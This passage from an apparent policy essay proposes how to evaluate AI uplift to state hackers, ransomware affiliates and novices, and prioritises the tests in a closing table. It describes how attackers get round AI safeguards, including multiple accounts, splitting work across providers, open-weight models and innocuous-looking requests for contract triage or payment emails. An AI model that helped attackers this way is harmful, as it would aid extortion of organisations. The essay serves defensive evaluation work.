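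A fall of one third is also large enough to matter, because it would let the same people attack 50% more organisations. At the $150 a day that Yu and colleagues paid, 40 testers would cost $30,000 for a week. Even at $1,000 a day, the fees would be $200,000, though building realistic companies might cost more.

A laboratory can't reproduce a real launderer or a victim's fear of losing the business, so researchers would have to combine the measured hours with police records and payment data to estimate profits. The measurement would still replace one of the least certain numbers in the affiliate's accounts.

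### Exploits and secrecy for states

States have experts and money, but they want particular targets and need to stay hidden. Tests of how much AI helps them should use up-to-date, well-protected software with unpublished flaws. Success should mean a reliable exploit that experts have checked, and the result should include the cost of failed attempts. The baseline should be an expert team with the same time and budget but no AI.

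Companies already do much of this. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the threshold. By then, the company was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

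Researchers have paid less attention to how AI affects an attacker's chance of staying undetected, which is also harder to measure. Suppose an expert team has a 1% chance of exposure per operation and AI's mistakes double it. Researchers would need about 2,300 simulated operations with AI and 2,300 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They should therefore have defenders hunt for the intruder, and record the number of alerts or the time until discovery. Either measure would show a difference in far fewer operations.

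Government institutes are better placed than companies to run these tests because they can compare AI with classified tools and know what a capable agency's staff can do. They should also test models that an agency could run on its own computers, since an agency may avoid hosted models to protect its secrets.

### How safeguards change the order

A test without safeguards measures what attackers could gain if they got around every restriction. Their actual gain depends on how much those restrictions hinder them, which differs between groups of attackers.

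Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that its generally available models block most cyber work, but security professionals can apply for one of three levels of wider access. Guru and colleagues add that Anthropic's most capable models have safeguards that block prohibited requests in real time, such as requests to develop ransomware or steal large amounts of data.

Suppose that every week a ban costs an attacker $50 and takes up three hours of work. A novice who makes $60 a week would probably give up. The affiliate in the earlier example makes about $4,000 a week without AI and $8,700 with it. Losing the $50 and three of 40 working hours would cost the affiliate about $700 a week, a modest expense that still leaves a gain from AI of roughly $4,000.

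Groups with more money can also maintain many accounts, divide work between AI companies or use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. A state can buy the hardware to run these models on a large scale. Bans can still hurt a state by exposing its operations, as Anthropic's detection of GTG-1002 did.

Some of the most valuable help for mid-tier groups is also hard to recognise as misuse. A request to develop ransomware looks suspicious, but an affiliate can already rent it. A request to summarise contracts and identify the most sensitive ones could come from a lawyer, and a request for a polite email about a late payment could come from any business. Safeguards designed to detect hacking may therefore block help with steps that were already easy and allow the help that saves an affiliate the most time. Evaluators can measure how often this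 happens only by testing the whole operation.

Evaluators should run each test with a hosted model under its normal safeguards, and again with the best open-weight model. If novices gain little from the hosted model and a lot from the open-weight one, the safeguards are working but will protect people only until open-weight models catch up. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly describes a limited period for strengthening defences before advanced offensive abilities become widely available. If affiliates gain almost as much from the hosted model as from the open-weight one, the safeguards don't block the tasks that matter to them.

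Comparisons with other companies' models can create a different problem. When Google assesses a model's remaining risk, it may consider whether a rival has already released a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards. This is a sensible way to judge one release, but every company could conclude that its own model adds little while attackers gain a great deal from all of them together. Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant risks from its models even if its own contribution is relatively small. Evaluators should report both how much a model adds and how much attackers gain from all available models together.

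### The case for starting with mid-tier groups

The next new evaluation should probably be a whole-operation trial for mid-tier groups. They already know how to cause expensive damage and get paid, so saving them working time could quickly lead to more victims. Safeguards hinder them relatively little. We would also learn more from this trial, because nobody has measured how many hours AI saves an affiliate, whereas recent tests have already shown that models can develop exploits and that agents can complete tasks that defeated novices.

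The best objection is that affiliates may not use the time they save to attack more people. SaferAI's experts expected only a modest rise in attempts, and saturation could make extra attacks less worthwhile. A trial can't show how affiliates would use the time, but finding that AI saves them little would largely rule out the concern that time savings will lead to more attacks. If the saving is large, police and AI companies would have a reason to check whether affiliates who use AI are taking on more victims.

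The argument for starting with novices is that there are so many of them that even a tiny share becoming effective could add many new attackers. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI companies avoid enabling novices, and the argument gets stronger as open-weight models improve. The main objection is that safeguards hinder novices most, and novices still need to get through the later stages of an attack. A cheap agent test for every new model would give some warning if this changed, so the large trial can wait until the agent starts succeeding against well-protected organisations.

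A state's exploits could lead to another worm like NotPetya, and that severity is the argument for testing state misuse first. But states keep their tools secret, so it is hard to know what AI adds. Companies already run the exploit tests most relevant to such disasters, and they should keep doing so, but they would probably learn less from another similar test than from the first trial of an affiliate's whole operation. A company with no exploit tests should start with those, because missing a Critical model could do far more harm than delaying a study of ransomware.

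Murray and colleagues point out that crossing a capability threshold doesn't show how much risk the resulting safeguards remove. Evaluators should therefore test again after the developer acts on any trigger below. The numbers are starting points, and evaluators should revise them when they have better data on attackers.

| Order | Population | Bottleneck | Test | Trigger for action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
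| Every new model | States | Exploits for well-protected targets, secrecy | Exploit development on current software, then operations against active defenders | Reliable new exploits without expert help, or AI stays hidden as long as an expert team: restrict access, protect the model from theft and give defenders early access |
| First new trial | Mid-tier criminal groups | Working time per victim | Whole operations with several victims, including data sorting and negotiation | One third fewer staff hours per victim without lower success: improve detection of the steps that save most time and warn likely victims |
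| Agent test for every new model, larger trial if it succeeds | Low-skill and high-volume actors | Skill and persistence | Agent with beginner's instructions, then a human uplift study with a choice of targets | One novice completes an operation against a well-protected organisation: strengthen safeguards and repeat with more people |
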